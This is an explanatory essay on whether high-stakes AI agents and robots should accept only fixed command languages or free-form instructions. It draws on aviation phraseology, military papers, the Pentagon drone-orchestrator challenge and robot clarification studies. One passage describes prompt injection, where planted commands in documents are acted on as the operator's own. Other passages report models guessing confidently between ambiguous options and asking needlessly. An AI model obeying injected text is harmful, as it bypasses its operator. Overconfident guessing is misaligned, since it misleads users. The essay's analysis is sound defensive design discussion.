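# Should high-stakes AI agents accept only constrained command languages?

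## What counts as a constrained command language

A constrained command language is a set of words, phrases or message forms with fixed meanings, and a system that uses one accepts no other commands. Pilots, air traffic controllers, ships' officers and soldiers use restricted phrases with one another because ordinary language is easy to misunderstand and their misunderstandings can kill people. Communication with robots used to be even more restricted, since people had to press a button or write a program to direct them. With language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, an operator (the person entitled to give the machine commands) can now move a robot arm or a vehicle by telling it what to do in whatever words come to mind.

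Designers of a machine heavy enough to injure someone can let it accept free-form instructions, meaning any wording the operator chooses, or make it reject any command that is not on a list. A machine that accepts any wording will sometimes act on a meaning the operator did not intend, while one limited to a list will sometimes stand still as an operator in a hurry searches for the right phrase. The choice matters most for embodied AI, which moves or controls physical equipment, because physical actions such as the swing of a crane cannot be undone.

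### From buttons to free speech

The most restricted command is a button. An emergency stop sends only one message, so the operator cannot word it badly. A set of fixed messages gives the operator more to choose from, as when air traffic controllers pick a ready-made data-link message and send it to the cockpit as text. For robots, *An LLM-powered Natural-to-Robotic Language Translation Framework with Correctness Guarantees* (2025) defines a small language in which each statement consists of a keyword, a number where one is needed, and a semicolon. For example, "TURNLEFT 90;" rotates the robot left by the given angle. Numbers must be positive, so an operator reverses the robot with BACKWARD, not with FORWARD and a negative number. A statement in this format cannot include qualifications such as "carefully" or "unless someone is in the way".

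Standard phraseology, the prescribed phrases that pilots and air traffic controllers use on the radio, allows much more. *Standard Phraseology* (Van Houwelingen, 2023) lists some of its vocabulary. ROGER means only "I have received all of your transmission", so a pilot who intends to obey says WILCO, for "will comply". The International Maritime Organization adopted its Standard Marine Communication Phrases for ships in 2001, and officers in charge of a watch on ships of 500 gross tonnage or more need to know them to get their certificates. "Starboard ten" is a complete order to hold the rudder ten degrees to starboard until someone countermands it. In the same list, "Steady" means to stop the ship's swing as fast as possible, while "Steady as she goes" means to keep the compass heading at the moment of the order. An untrained person would probably not guess that these are different manoeuvres.

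Van Houwelingen notes that pilots revert to plain language in emergencies that standard phraseology does not cover, and that no controller ignores them for doing so. A machine that accepted only listed commands would be stricter than the human practice it is modeled on.

A controlled natural language lets the operator write whole sentences, within limits. Kuhn (2015), in *A Survey and Classification of Controlled Natural Languages*, defines it as a constructed language that restricts the vocabulary, grammar or meanings of one natural language but keeps most of its natural properties. Ford began developing one in 1990 for its assembly-line instructions. A typical sentence, "OBTAIN ENGINE BLOCK HEATER ASSEMBLY FROM STOCK", has an imperative verb followed by a noun phrase. A program called a parser checks each sentence against the language's grammar, and Ford's software can list the parts a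 job needs and calculate the labour time from the text.

Free-form instructions, such as "Move the wooden block to the edge of the table," are at the other end. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) uses this example in its study of instructions that a robot should ask about before acting. If there are several wooden blocks on the table, the robot should ask which one to move.

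These forms run from least to most freedom for the operator. How reliably a computer can recover the meaning is a separate matter. Kuhn graded a hundred languages from 1 to 5 for precision, the degree to which a sentence's meaning follows from its words alone, with ordinary English at 1 and propositional logic at 5. The aviation and maritime radio phraseologies get a 2 because they are much less ambiguous than English but still too loose for reliable automatic interpretation. Ford's language gets a 3. Attempto Controlled English, whose sentences software converts into first-order logic, gets a 4. Kuhn's grades predate today's language models, which produce a workable reading of most English sentences, but the grades still show that copying the pilots' phrasebook into a robot would not, by itself, yield a language that a simple parser could handle. Across the hundred languages, the more precise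 ones tended to be able to express less (a rank correlation of −0.66).

### Ambiguity, context and checking

A wording is ambiguous when it has more than one meaning. In an example from Freestone's *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command*, a paper for the Australian Army, a traveller asks an AI agent for a flight "next Wednesday", and the agent may book the coming Wednesday or the one a week later. A wording depends on context when it leaves out something the listener has to find elsewhere. Yeke and colleagues give the example "Move that over there", which is clear if the speaker is pointing, but a robot that has only the sentence can't tell what to move or where. People hardly notice either problem in conversation because they are in the same room, remember what was said earlier and know many of the same things. In a programming language, Freestone points out, each symbol has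 one meaning and the programmer has to spell out everything the computer will need.

IMO's phrases replace individual words that are ambiguous. "You may enter the fairway" could grant permission or mention a possibility, so the approved version is "ANSWER. You have permission to enter the fairway." The capitalised word is one of eight message markers, which indicate the type of message that follows. "You should anchor in anchorage B 3" becomes "ADVICE. Anchor in anchorage B 3", so the listener knows it is not an order.

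Fixed meanings do not remove the need for context, but they can limit which context counts. "Steady as she goes" has one fixed meaning, yet a helmsman must look at the compass to obey it, and the definition specifies where to look. A robot's command language could likewise tie a phrase to a particular part of the machine state (the current condition of the equipment and its surroundings), such as the robot's speed or whether a guard is closed.

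Fixed phrases don't help if the listener mishears them, so people who rely on them check what was heard. In a readback, the receiver repeats the instruction so that the sender can catch errors. Pilots must read back the safety-related parts of a clearance. On a ship's bridge, the helmsman repeats the order, turns the ship, and calls out "Steady on one eight two" once it is on that heading, and the officer acknowledges. Readbacks only work if the sender listens, and van Houwelingen has known controllers and pilots to let a wrong one pass.

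A back-brief goes further than a readback, because the receiver restates in its own words what it has understood and what it will do. A travel clerk who reads back "next Wednesday" can still book the wrong day, but if the clerk says "I'll get you on the evening flight on the 16th", the traveller has a chance to object. The difference between the two checks is greater with machines, because software can repeat a sentence without interpreting any of it. A robot's readback shows little more than that its microphone and speech recognition worked. Back-briefs take time, though, and Freestone adds that they cannot ensure the system will do what it has described.

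### How a machine takes an instruction

A parser checks whether the input matches its rules for valid commands. It accepts "TURNLEFT 90;", but for "Turn left a bit" it returns an error and nothing moves, because no rule allows "a bit" where a number belongs.

A language model has no such rule for its input. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts them into numbers. The model uses these numbers to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This procedure produces output for any string of characters. Freestone treats this as a break with all earlier software, because a computer ignores code that is not well formed, while a language model generates text in response to questions, data and gibberish alike.

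A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction in words directly into robot movements. *When Does Language Matter?* (2026) describes the cycle. At each step $t$ the model receives an observation $o_t$, made up of camera images and sometimes readings from the robot's own sensors, together with the instruction $l$. It encodes both as tokens, processes them jointly and outputs an action $a_t$, a row of numbers that stand for such things as joint velocities and the movement of the gripper. In the usual notation,

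$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid o_t, l),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the trained model, or policy, and $\theta$ its learned parameters. The robot moves, the camera records a slightly different scene, and the cycle starts again. The formula yields an action for every possible $l$, including nonsense. No row of numbers means "I did not understand". The nearest equivalent is a row that keeps the arm still, and the model will produce it only if training has made that likely.

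A robot model can act on text that contains no command. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) replaced an instruction to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket with "fdsgfdsgsd" or "xxx", and the simulated arm carried out nearly the same movement. Models differ in how much they depend on the instruction. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) gave three models an empty instruction on one set of simulated tasks, and one still succeeded in 96% of runs, another in about 32%, and the last in none. But a model that fails a task hasn't necessarily rejected the command. In *ConflictVLA-Bench*, Hou, Wu and Chang (2026) gave eight models contradictory or impossible instructions, and even in the runs that failed, the arm often kept heading for the original object.

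Developers can train or prompt a model to decline instructions. Yeke and colleagues tested vision-language models, which plan a robot's actions from an image and a sentence, on 6,069 instructions that called for a question or a refusal. The best model held back on 39.0% of them. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, Google's planner for robots, held back on 16.5%. The most effective change to its prompt raised that to 93.6%, but the planner still went ahead on about one instruction in sixteen. A model only tends to refuse, so its refusal rate has to be measured, whereas a parser always rejects a command that its grammar doesn't allow.

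### Words, actions and speakers

A parser can reliably check only a command's form, so it will accept "FORWARD 50;" even when there is a wall in front of the robot. Preventing the collision requires restricting what the robot may do, regardless of the commands it receives. The classic device for this is an interlock, a rule built into equipment that blocks an action until a safety condition holds. For example, a press with an interlock will not close while its guard is open, even if the operator's command is well formed.

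Designers can also restrict who may give commands. In IMO's phrases, a message marked INSTRUCTION is assumed to come from a traffic station, a naval vessel or other "fully authorized personnel". Freestone recommends role-based access control, a common security practice that bases what users can access on their rank or clearance.

A command system can limit words, actions or speakers without limiting the other two. "Emergency full ahead" is a fixed phrase, but it orders about the most drastic thing a ship's engines can do. A lift that took requests in any wording could still only travel between floors. Sometimes limiting the words also limits the actions. In the robot language with TURNLEFT, each keyword stands for one skill, so an operator cannot order anything that lacks a keyword. Limits on speakers are unusually hard to enforce with language models, because instructions and data reach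 them through the same channel. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants a command, possibly with flawless wording, in a web page or document that the model will read, and the model may act on it as if the operator had given it.

The distinction matters when weighing evidence. If an interlock prevents an accident, that is evidence for interlocks, but it does not show whether the operator's vocabulary also needed limits.

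There are three positions on what vocabulary these agents should accept. The first is that machines that can do serious harm should accept only a constrained command language. Freestone comes close to this position, arguing that the army should keep systems that take natural-language prompts out of high-stakes tasks. The second is that operators should speak freely, and developers should make the models robust enough to understand them, to ask when an instruction is unclear and to refuse when it is dangerous. The third is to add a translation layer, software (now usually a language model) that converts free-form instructions into commands from a fixed set. *Precise Robot Command Understanding Using Grammar-Constrained Large Language Models* (2026) proposes this approach for industrial robots.

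## The case for accepting only constrained commands

Freestone's argument concerns the language people use to instruct language models, so it would still apply to a much better model. Most criticism of these models concerns mistakes that developers can hope to train away. Freestone studies the philosophy of autonomous systems at the Australian National University and was a fellow of the Australian Army Research Centre in 2024–25. The Centre published the paper in 2026 with a notice that the paper's views are not necessarily army policy.

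### A language that did not evolve for command

Freestone defines command broadly, as controlling another's behaviour without direct force, and treats all communication as an attempt at it. Sending a signal takes energy, so natural selection favours it only where the sender gains, often at the receiver's expense. Honest signals need shared interests. Bees that show each other where to find pollen, for example, are close genetic relatives and have little reason to mislead. A threatened cat, by contrast, misleads its opponent by arching its back and raising its fur, which makes it look bigger than it is. People talk to relatives, strangers and rivals, so on this account their languages evolved for both cooperation and deception. Irony depends on both, as does the politician's dog whistle, which means one thing to supporters and another to everyone else.

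Natural language is ambiguous and relies on context. Freestone borrows an example from the psychologist Steven Pinker: Ralph is an elephant, elephants live in Africa, and elephants have tusks. Readers conclude that Ralph lives in the same Africa as other elephants but has his own tusks, although the sentences state neither. Leaving such things unstated lets speakers get by with a small stock of common words, but it fails when the listener lacks the knowledge that the speaker left out.

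For AI, the most important step in the argument is Freestone's claim that "the models will improve, the medium (NL) will not", where NL stands for natural language. If an order does not specify which of two gates to open, a better model may guess more accurately, but the order still lacks that information.

Finally, armies already restrict their language, even though their soldiers share a country, training and usually a mother tongue. Freestone cites the charge of the Light Brigade and the Battle of Gettysburg as disasters that followed from vague orders. Armies now use phonetic alphabets, readbacks and fixed formats such as SMEAC, which divides an order into situation, mission, execution, administration and logistics, and command and signal. In an earlier article for the Centre, *Are Large Language Models Safe for Military Use?*, Freestone finds it ironic that an army would spend generations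 standardising its communications and then adopt the least constrained software yet devised.

These steps are not equally strong. The evolutionary one adds little, because a foreman directing a forklift isn't trying to deceive it, and anyone can demonstrate ambiguity without knowing its origin. The military precedent shows that armies think restriction is worthwhile, but error counts from aviation are a better test of whether it works. The claim about the medium is correct but incomplete, because misunderstandings depend on what the listener knows as well as on the words. Freestone accepts this, and expects that a model that kept learning from its users would misunderstand them much less. The steps still support a narrower claim that when neither the words nor the surroundings settle what the operator meant, any model has to guess or ask, and a robot moves just as smoothly when its guess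 is wrong.

### What Freestone recommends

The first of the paper's sixteen recommendations is to "Restrict LLMs and agents to low-stakes, non-operational tasks", such as summarising, translating and searching internal databases. Freestone sets a low threshold for high stakes, which includes any consequence the Australian Defence Force would grade as moderate, major or catastrophic, and excludes only the insignificant and minor grades. The paper says the army should avoid using agents for direct action or autonomous decisions in open-ended environments. It also says agents should not issue orders or interact directly with command-and-control systems, except possibly in simulations and tightly controlled tests. It recommends that a human approve any output that may lead to action outside the system.

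Freestone's advice on wording is milder. The army should enforce structured prompts "where practical", for instance by making users fill in a form with named fields, though this may be more trouble than it is worth for some applications. It should also build in back-briefs or clarifying questions as a minimum safeguard against misinterpretation. Freestone prefers back-briefs to highly structured prompts in many circumstances, partly because a system that asks questions gradually teaches its users to give more precise instructions.

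Freestone would keep language-prompted agents away from dangerous work rather than let them do it using a restricted language. The case for a constrained command language adds that Freestone's objection does not apply to a machine that accepts only listed commands, because it does not take natural language as input. A structured prompt is not enough, since a language model still processes the fields of a form as text, and Freestone notes that attackers can manipulate models even through restricted formats. To get the benefit of a closed list, designers have to put a parser between the operator and the machine that rejects anything not on the list.

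### Dijkstra's narrow interface

Computer scientists once had a similar argument about programming languages. Many programmers in the 1960s expected these languages to become more and more like English until anyone could use one. In *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, Dijkstra (1979) attacked the underlying assumption that people would have less work if the machine did a larger share.

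Dijkstra, one of the founders of modern programming, replied that the total amount of work is not fixed, because communicating across an interface is work too, and a badly chosen interface can add to the load on both sides. Experience had taught programmers to prefer "narrow interfaces", which allow only a few kinds of message. He therefore considered formal symbols a privilege, because a few simple rules exclude nonsense that people can hardly avoid in their native tongue. With algebra, schoolchildren can do what once took a genius. He thought everyday language feels natural because people can easily use it to make statements "the nonsense of which is not obvious".

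The essay's most useful point for heavy machinery is about error messages. Dijkstra considered it a significant improvement in programming languages that many silly mistakes now produced an error message instead of a wrong answer. He added that some programmers found the messages more annoying than the wrong answers. A crane operator might feel the same about a crane that refuses an order, but a crane that carries out a mistaken order moves a real load.

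Dijkstra also suspected that machines programmable in a native tongue would be as hard to build as to use. Language models have refuted the part about building them. *FASTRIC* (2025), which proposes a specification language for prompts, says instruction training lets models interpret unrestricted language, whereas early restricted versions of English such as Attempto "failed to scale". Dijkstra's claim that such machines would be hard to use is separate, because a vague sentence remains vague even when a machine can act on it. He supported that claim with the history of mathematics and a programmer's experience, but no measurements.

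A recent programming project gives it some support. Henniger, Chong and Amin (2026), in *Djinnlang*, let a language model write all the code but require the human's specification to leave nothing open. To ask for the largest number in a list, the programmer states two facts about the result: it is in the list, and no number in the list exceeds it. The model must then prove that the specification allows only one result for each input, and a separate program checks the proof. In symbols,

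$$\forall x, o_1, o_2.\ \mathit{pre}(x) \land q(x,o_1) \land q(x,o_2) \implies o_1 = o_2,$$

where $\mathit{pre}(x)$ means that $x$ is a permitted input and $q(x,o)$ means that output $o$ meets the specification. If the programmer leaves out the second fact, every number in the list qualifies, the proof fails for most lists, and the system rejects the specification. A further proof has to show that at least one result exists, which rules out contradictory specifications.

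A command language could adopt the same test, with the command and the machine state as the input and the intended action as the output. Each command would then have exactly one meaning in each state. Henniger and colleagues have an easier job, however, because they can describe a sorting program's output completely in mathematics, and nobody has a comparable description of putting a pallet down gently.

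### Attempts at a battle management language

Armed forces used lists of fixed messages long before they had computers. Galvin's *Battle Management Language*, a paper for a NATO lecture series, describes the twenty-eight flags and printed code that Lord Howe had for the British fleet in 1782. At Trafalgar in 1805, Nelson reportedly wanted to signal that England "confides" that every man will do his duty. The signals officer suggested "expects", which changed the meaning slightly but was faster to send, because the code book had a signal for it and the crew would have had to spell out "confides" letter by letter.

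Galvin criticizes the language in today's military manuals, which often lacks structure and clear rules and is "riddled with ambiguity and overlapping definitions". Officers can usually work out what an order means, but a simulation that has to move units in response cannot. A battle management language is meant to be a standard, unambiguous way to express orders that both people and computers can interpret.

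NATO has worked on such a language for years. One research group began work on a version for coalitions in 2006, and a second held its final demonstration at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, in 2013. A 2010 workshop concluded that the technology was not ready for operational use, though in many cases even a rudimentary version was better than none. Freestone concluded in 2026 that no language yet works both for people talking to one another and for people or machines instructing machines.

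The more limited aim of connecting computers has gone better. The Simulation Interoperability Standards Organization's C2SIM standard lets command systems and simulations exchange orders and other information. According to TNO's *C2SIM Specification*, the standard defines a common data model, and systems send each other messages in XML, a text format with labelled fields. Software can check each message against a schema, which lists the permitted fields and what they may contain. C2SIM shows that allies can agree on a form of order that a computer can check. But it connects command systems to simulations, so it provides no evidence that real weapons or vehicles are safer when people command them this way.

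### Counting the commands

A closed list also makes testing easier, and a small invented example shows by how much. Suppose a driverless vehicle in a freight yard understands six verbs, such as COLLECT, DELIVER and PARK, and each needs one of 40 places and one of three speeds. "DELIVER BAY 12 SLOW" is a complete command. The vehicle has

$$6 \times 40 \times 3 = 720$$

possible commands. If a test takes one minute, engineers can try every command in 12 hours. They could do it again after each software update, and at the end they would know how the vehicle interprets everything an operator is able to order.

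No one can test every possible free-form instruction. A vocabulary of 1,000 words gives $10^{30}$ ten-word strings. Nearly all are nonsense, but a vision-language-action model produces a movement for nonsense too. Testers have to try a sample and hope that operators will give instructions like those in the sample.

The advantage shrinks quickly as the language grows. A seventh verb would add only 120 commands, but letting the operator join two commands, as in "COLLECT BAY 3 SLOW THEN DELIVER BAY 12 FAST", would allow $720^2 = 518{,}400$ combinations.

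| What the engineers test | Cases | Time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|
| Single commands | 720 | 12 hours |
| Single commands from each of 40 starting places | 28,800 | 20 days |
| Two commands joined | 518,400 | 360 days |
| Three commands joined | 373,248,000 | about 710 years |

Simulation would speed up testing, but each extra command still multiplies the number of cases by 720. A language expressive enough to satisfy every operator would be about as hard to test exhaustively as English.

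Designers can avoid some of the growth in test cases by requiring the vehicle to finish each command and stop before it accepts another, with nothing carried over except its location. Testing every command from every starting place, 28,800 cases in all, then covers sequences of any length. Words like "while" and "unless" would undo this because they make the meaning of one command depend on another. The argument from testability therefore favours short, separate commands, and it weakens with each convenience that designers add.

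Even a complete test of the 720 commands covers only the vehicle's response to its orders, not rain, worn brakes or a person stepping out from behind a trailer. The yard needs sensors and interlocks for those hazards, whatever language the operator uses.

### Rejection, audit and responsibility

Besides giving commands clear meanings, a closed list lets the operator find out about a misunderstanding before anything has moved, because the parser rejects an order such as "DELIVER BAY 12 CAREFULLY".

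Accepting only listed commands protects only against mistakes that fall outside the list. An operator who says bay 13 instead of bay 12 has still given a valid command. Dijkstra called machine code needlessly risky because it had almost no redundancy, so a slip was likely to produce another valid instruction. The yard could add redundancy by giving each bay a number and an unrelated word, such as "12 MAPLE" and "13 RIVER". The parser would then reject "13 MAPLE", but every command would be longer.

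Constrained commands also make logs more useful. After an accident, an investigator who finds "DELIVER BAY 12 FAST" in the log can look up the command's definition, count how often operators gave it before and run it again. A log of free-form instructions records the operator's words but not how the model interpreted them. Running the same instruction again may not reveal that interpretation, because the model's output can vary between runs.

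Fixed definitions also help establish who was at fault. If the operator ordered Bay 12 and the vehicle drove to Bay 13, the manufacturer is at fault. If the operator ordered the wrong bay, the operator is at fault. If the speed set for SLOW was too fast for a yard full of people, whoever set it is at fault. But if the order was "take this over to the usual place, quickly", the operator and the manufacturer can each claim that the other misinterpreted it.

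Freestone stresses that an army cannot court-martial an agent, so a person has to answer for what the agent does. The paper suggests making personnel responsible for misunderstandings, so that they check a system's output before carrying out its orders. It is fairer to hold people responsible when they choose from 720 defined commands than when they have to predict how a neural network will interpret a sentence. But a manufacturer could exploit the list to blame an operator who picked the nearest available command in a hurry.

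### Who does the interpreting

A common objection to constrained commands is that they shift the work of interpretation to the operator, who has to turn "get that trailer out of the way" into a verb, a place and a speed. Freestone acknowledges this difficulty, noting that a programming language may have fewer than a hundred expressions, but beginners struggle more with making everything about a task explicit than with learning those expressions.

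Henniger and colleagues consider the same objection to their own system, that they are "merely kicking the can down the road". They accept that precise specifications will not eliminate bugs, but reply that a specification often takes fewer lines than the program would and is closer to how the programmer thinks about the task. Contradictions in a specification also appear before the program runs, because no program can satisfy them.

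The reply applies fairly well to the freight yard. The operator usually has information the vehicle lacks about where the trailer should go, so the operator should decide, and a closed list of commands requires that decision before the vehicle moves. Some of the work also disappears, because designers decide once how fast SLOW is and nobody has to infer from the tone of a sentence how fast the speaker wanted the vehicle to go.

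The case for constrained commands is weaker when the vehicle has information the operator lacks. An operator who can't see which bays are empty would do better to say "any free bay" and let the vehicle find one with its sensors. Designers can add NEAREST FREE BAY as a forty-first place, which adds 18 commands, but only if they think of it in advance. When nothing on the list fits, the operator has to choose the nearest substitute, as Nelson's signals officer did with "expects". Sailors could still tell what Nelson meant, but a vehicle will carry out the substitute exactly.

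Freestone's preference for back-briefs reflects this loss of flexibility, but a yard can use back-briefs with constrained commands. Designers can write a confirmation for each of the 720 commands in advance and store it in the same table entry as the movement, so that the two always match. A language model generates its back-brief, and its action may not follow it. Confirmation doesn't help, though, when the command the operator needs is missing. If a trailer catches fire beside a fuel tank and the list has no verb for pushing, the vehicle will reject every order to push the trailer clear.

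## The case for free-form instructions and robust models

If a vehicle accepted free-form instructions, an operator could tell it to push a burning trailer clear, even if none of its designers had thought of a fire. Anyone who speaks English can describe a new situation with words they already know. With a closed list of commands, somebody has to foresee the situation, add a command for it and teach it to the operators. On this view, developers should improve the machine rather than restrict the operator's wording.

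A vehicle may understand the instruction but be unable to carry it out. If nobody foresaw the fire, the model's training probably included few burning trailers, so the push may go badly, though a clumsy push may still be better than none.

People in trouble also tend to use ordinary words. Even pilots do in some emergencies, and a yard operator with a day's training would probably do so sooner. Some people who need to command a machine will have no training. A visitor who sees the vehicle pinning someone against a wall will shout "Back up!", and a vehicle that accepts only "REVERSE 2 SLOW" will stay where it is. An emergency stop button would not help, because it would keep the person pinned.

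### The Orchestrator challenge

The US military is paying companies to build an interface of this kind. On 13 January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office in Silicon Valley, offered up to 100 million dollars in prizes for an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator. *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) calls for software that translates a commander's intent, expressed by voice, text or touch, into "machine execution". One person could then direct a mixed fleet of air, ground and sea drones. According to NextGen Defense, the software has to work with existing vehicles and keep within limits set by the operator. Companies compete in increasingly difficult sprints and are eliminated if they fail one.

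Lieutenant General Frank Donovan directs the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which is running the challenge with the unit and the Navy. He wants people to "work the way they already command", using plain language to express effects, constraints, timing and priorities instead of clicking through menus or programming behaviours. Commanders also can't spare troops to operate one drone at a time, as Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* (2026) points out.

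Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026) says the aim is to let an ordinary servicemember command a whole group of drones without special training. Its reporter adds that most people talk faster than they type, especially under stress, and that troops in combat want their hands on a weapon and their eyes on their surroundings. These are good reasons for voice control, but they don't settle which words the software should accept, because a soldier who remembers a fixed phrase can say it as easily as any other.

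The sample commands in the guidance for companies are less free than Donovan's description suggests. "Place crafts 1-5 in echelon left" uses a standard military term for a diagonal formation. Another tells the vehicles to hold position and save their batteries "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo", which requires someone to have already marked Line Bravo on a map. A soldier who can give these orders has had some training in how to word them. But a short list of commands would lose what the second order can express, which is an action, a priority and an exception together, with the software left to judge what counts as a threat. Words like "unless" would also make the freight yard's commands impossible to test one at a time.

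OpenAI joined the competition as a partner of two defence companies that the Pentagon had selected. Its technology would only translate commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions, according to two unnamed people in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026). It would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have authority over targeting. Commanders could therefore give orders in free-form language, while the drones would receive more formal instructions. This keeps the language model away from the weapons, but a mistranslated order would still reach the drones as a valid instruction.

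Google's proposal was among the successful ones, but the company told the government on 11 February that it was withdrawing. The decision followed an internal ethics review, according to records described in Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). Google left only a few weeks after submitting its proposal, so its withdrawal provides little evidence about whether voice control works.

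The Pentagon has yet to release results. On 19 November it announced that the programme had advanced and that it would publish the results when the challenge was complete (Newsroom America, *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets*, 2026). For now, the challenge is good evidence of what commanders want, but it can't show how often the software misunderstands them.

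### Why emergency services gave up codes

US emergency services have already moved from a restricted language to ordinary words. For decades, police and other agencies used ten-codes on the radio, such as "10-4" for "message received". The codes saved airtime, but agencies gave the same number different meanings, which became a serious problem when several police departments, fire crews and ambulance services responded to the same disaster.

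In December 2006 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) explained its policy in an alert called *NIMS and Use of Plain Language*. NIMS is the National Incident Management System, the common set of procedures for US emergencies. The policy required plain language in events involving several agencies, jurisdictions or professions, and federal preparedness grants depended on compliance. FEMA's main reason was safety, because responders from elsewhere have to understand what they hear. Agencies could still use codes internally, but FEMA strongly encouraged plain language there too, so that responders would practise every day the words they would need in a disaster.

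This is a useful precedent for machines that strangers may have to command. If every manufacturer had its own command list, a fire crew arriving at the freight yard would face the ten-code problem again. But ten-codes caused trouble because agencies used different lists, and a single national list would also have solved the problem if the agencies had managed to agree on one. FEMA's plain language was not entirely free-form, since NIMS also standardises the names of positions, facilities and equipment. The listener was also a person, who could ask what an unfamiliar phrase meant.

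### Robots that ask

Clarifying questions address much of Freestone's objection that a better model cannot supply what an order leaves out. A machine that asks "The north gate or the south one?" can get the answer from the person who knows. The operator doesn't have to learn anything beforehand, because the question lists the choices.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask-to-Clarify*, built a robot arm that waits and asks a question when an instruction is ambiguous. If a user tells it to put "the fruit" on the plate, it has to find out whether they mean the apple, the peach or the orange. A small vision-language model, trained to mark ambiguous instructions, handles the conversation, and a second model moves the arm. The system can also refuse an instruction, for example when the object is missing.

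Lin and colleagues tested the robot on 11 tasks, with 20 trials each. It identified the right object and finished the task in 82.7% of trials. The best standard vision-language-action model they tested succeeded in 79.1%, even though it received complete instructions from the start. Giving the new system complete instructions barely changed its success rate, which suggests that most of its failures were errors in movement. In the hardest task, dropping a cube through a slot, it succeeded half the time. The training conversations had one to three rounds of questions, but the researchers did not report how many questions the robot asked in the tests.

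The result is narrow because the model was trained on conversations about the same kinds of task as the tests, including questions about the same fruits and colours. The model also lost its ability to ask questions completely when the researchers let the training for movement alter the conversational model, so they had to freeze that model to preserve the ability. A developer could accidentally remove a robot's ability to ask in the same way, so testers would need to check for it after each update. A parser doesn't have this weakness, because its rules stay the same until someone rewrites them.

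How many questions a robot needs depends on which ones it chooses. Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026), in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions*, have the robot list the objects that fit a request such as "bring me a drink", then compute how much it would learn by asking about each attribute. For a set of candidates $C$ and an attribute $a$, the information gain is

$$IG(a) = H(C) - H(C \mid a),$$

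where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose there are four equally likely drinks, two red, one green and one white. The uncertainty is 2 bits. Asking about colour leaves 1 bit if the answer is red and none otherwise, or half a bit on average, so the question gains 1.5 bits. If all four are the same size, asking about size gains nothing. Where attributes tie, the robot asks about the one that people remember most easily, according to a survey of 1,200 participants.

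The method identified the right object 88.5% of the time on a set of 120 scenes. The evaluation allowed exactly one question, but a robot in use could ask another. However, Terashima and colleagues left out any object that the vision-language model had failed to detect, which a robot couldn't ask about.

### Confident mistakes

A robot asks for clarification only if its software classifies the instruction as ambiguous. If the model assigns high confidence to a wrong interpretation, the robot will act on it without asking. This is the most serious objection to relying on robust models.

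Rana, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Scene Graph-Based Ambiguity Resolution in Robotic Task Planning*, found that such mistakes were most likely when two objects matched the description. In 400 simulated trials, their planner had to pick up and place objects, and could ask a question first. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model, it recognised the ambiguity in 99% of trials with a vague instruction and 96% of those with a missing object. When two objects matched, it recognised the ambiguity in only 77% of trials and completed the task correctly in 51%. The planner can't complete the task if the block is missing, but if there are two red blocks, it can pick up either one and carry on. In a freight yard, such a planner would have more trouble with an instruction to move the blue trailer if there were two blue trailers than if there were none.

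Ordinary success rates can hide this kind of guessing and make an agent seem to understand the user. *EgoUseBench* (2026) tested software agents that choose items on websites for a user. One model, Terra, ended up with the right item in 23 of 28 runs, but in 20 of those 23, at least two items still fitted the request when it made its choice.

A robot can also be overconfident once it is moving. *CalVLA* (2026) describes robots that keep issuing confident actions after missing a grasp. They learned by imitating demonstrations, which teaches a model what to do next but not whether the attempt will succeed.

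Developers can make models ask for clarification more often, but the models then tend to ask needlessly too. *AmbiSteer* (Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026) combined prompts with changes to the internal activations of three vision-language models. The models asked for clarification or listed the possible meanings much more often, both when a question about an image was ambiguous and when it was clear. Training can improve the balance. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026), a text-based agent and not a robot, asked for clarification on 85.6% of underspecified instructions, missing about one in seven, and was right about whether to ask in 83.95% of all cases.

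A better remedy is to measure how overconfident a model is and correct for it. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) does this with a robot arm. The arm's software generates ten possible movements, predicts the outcome of each and describes that outcome in words. A vision-language model then estimates how likely it is that the user wants each outcome, with "none of the above" as an extra option.

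The researchers first ran the system on 80 examples for which they knew the correct options. They gave each example a score: 1 minus the lowest probability that the model assigned to any correct option during the task. A high score means that the model had nearly ruled out something correct. For a target of 85%, the threshold $\hat q$ is the 69th-lowest of the 80 scores. In a new situation $x$, the robot keeps every option $y$ for which

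$$P(y \mid x) \ge 1 - \hat q.$$

If one movement is left, the robot carries it out. If several options are left, it asks. If only "none of the above" is left, it asks a person to take over the controls.

Suppose the threshold is 0.9, so the robot keeps any option with a probability of at least 10%. For "move the cup to a bin", the model might give the clean bin 80% and the dirty bin 18%. The robot keeps both options and asks which bin to use, whereas without the threshold it would choose the clean bin. An overconfident model gets higher scores on the examples, which raises the threshold. The robot then keeps more options and asks more often, even though the model is no less confident.

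In the cup task, an uncalibrated version raised the success rate by 45 percentage points over the basic robot when instructions were clear, but by only 15 when they were ambiguous. Calibration and questions added another 15 points with ambiguous instructions, or three more successes in 20 trials. The researchers also had to change how the model estimated probabilities, making it list what the user might have meant before it judged the movements. When they had it reason step by step instead, some versions asked for clarification nearly every time.

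Yuan and colleagues prove that the robot keeps all the correct options at least 85% of the time. A designer can set a higher target, but the robot will then ask more questions. The proof holds only if new situations come from the same distribution as the examples, so it doesn't cover unforeseen situations like the burning trailer, which were the main reason for wanting free-form instructions. Supporters can fairly reply that the closed list doesn't help in those situations either. Whether an unreliable guess is better than a refusal then depends on how much damage each could do.

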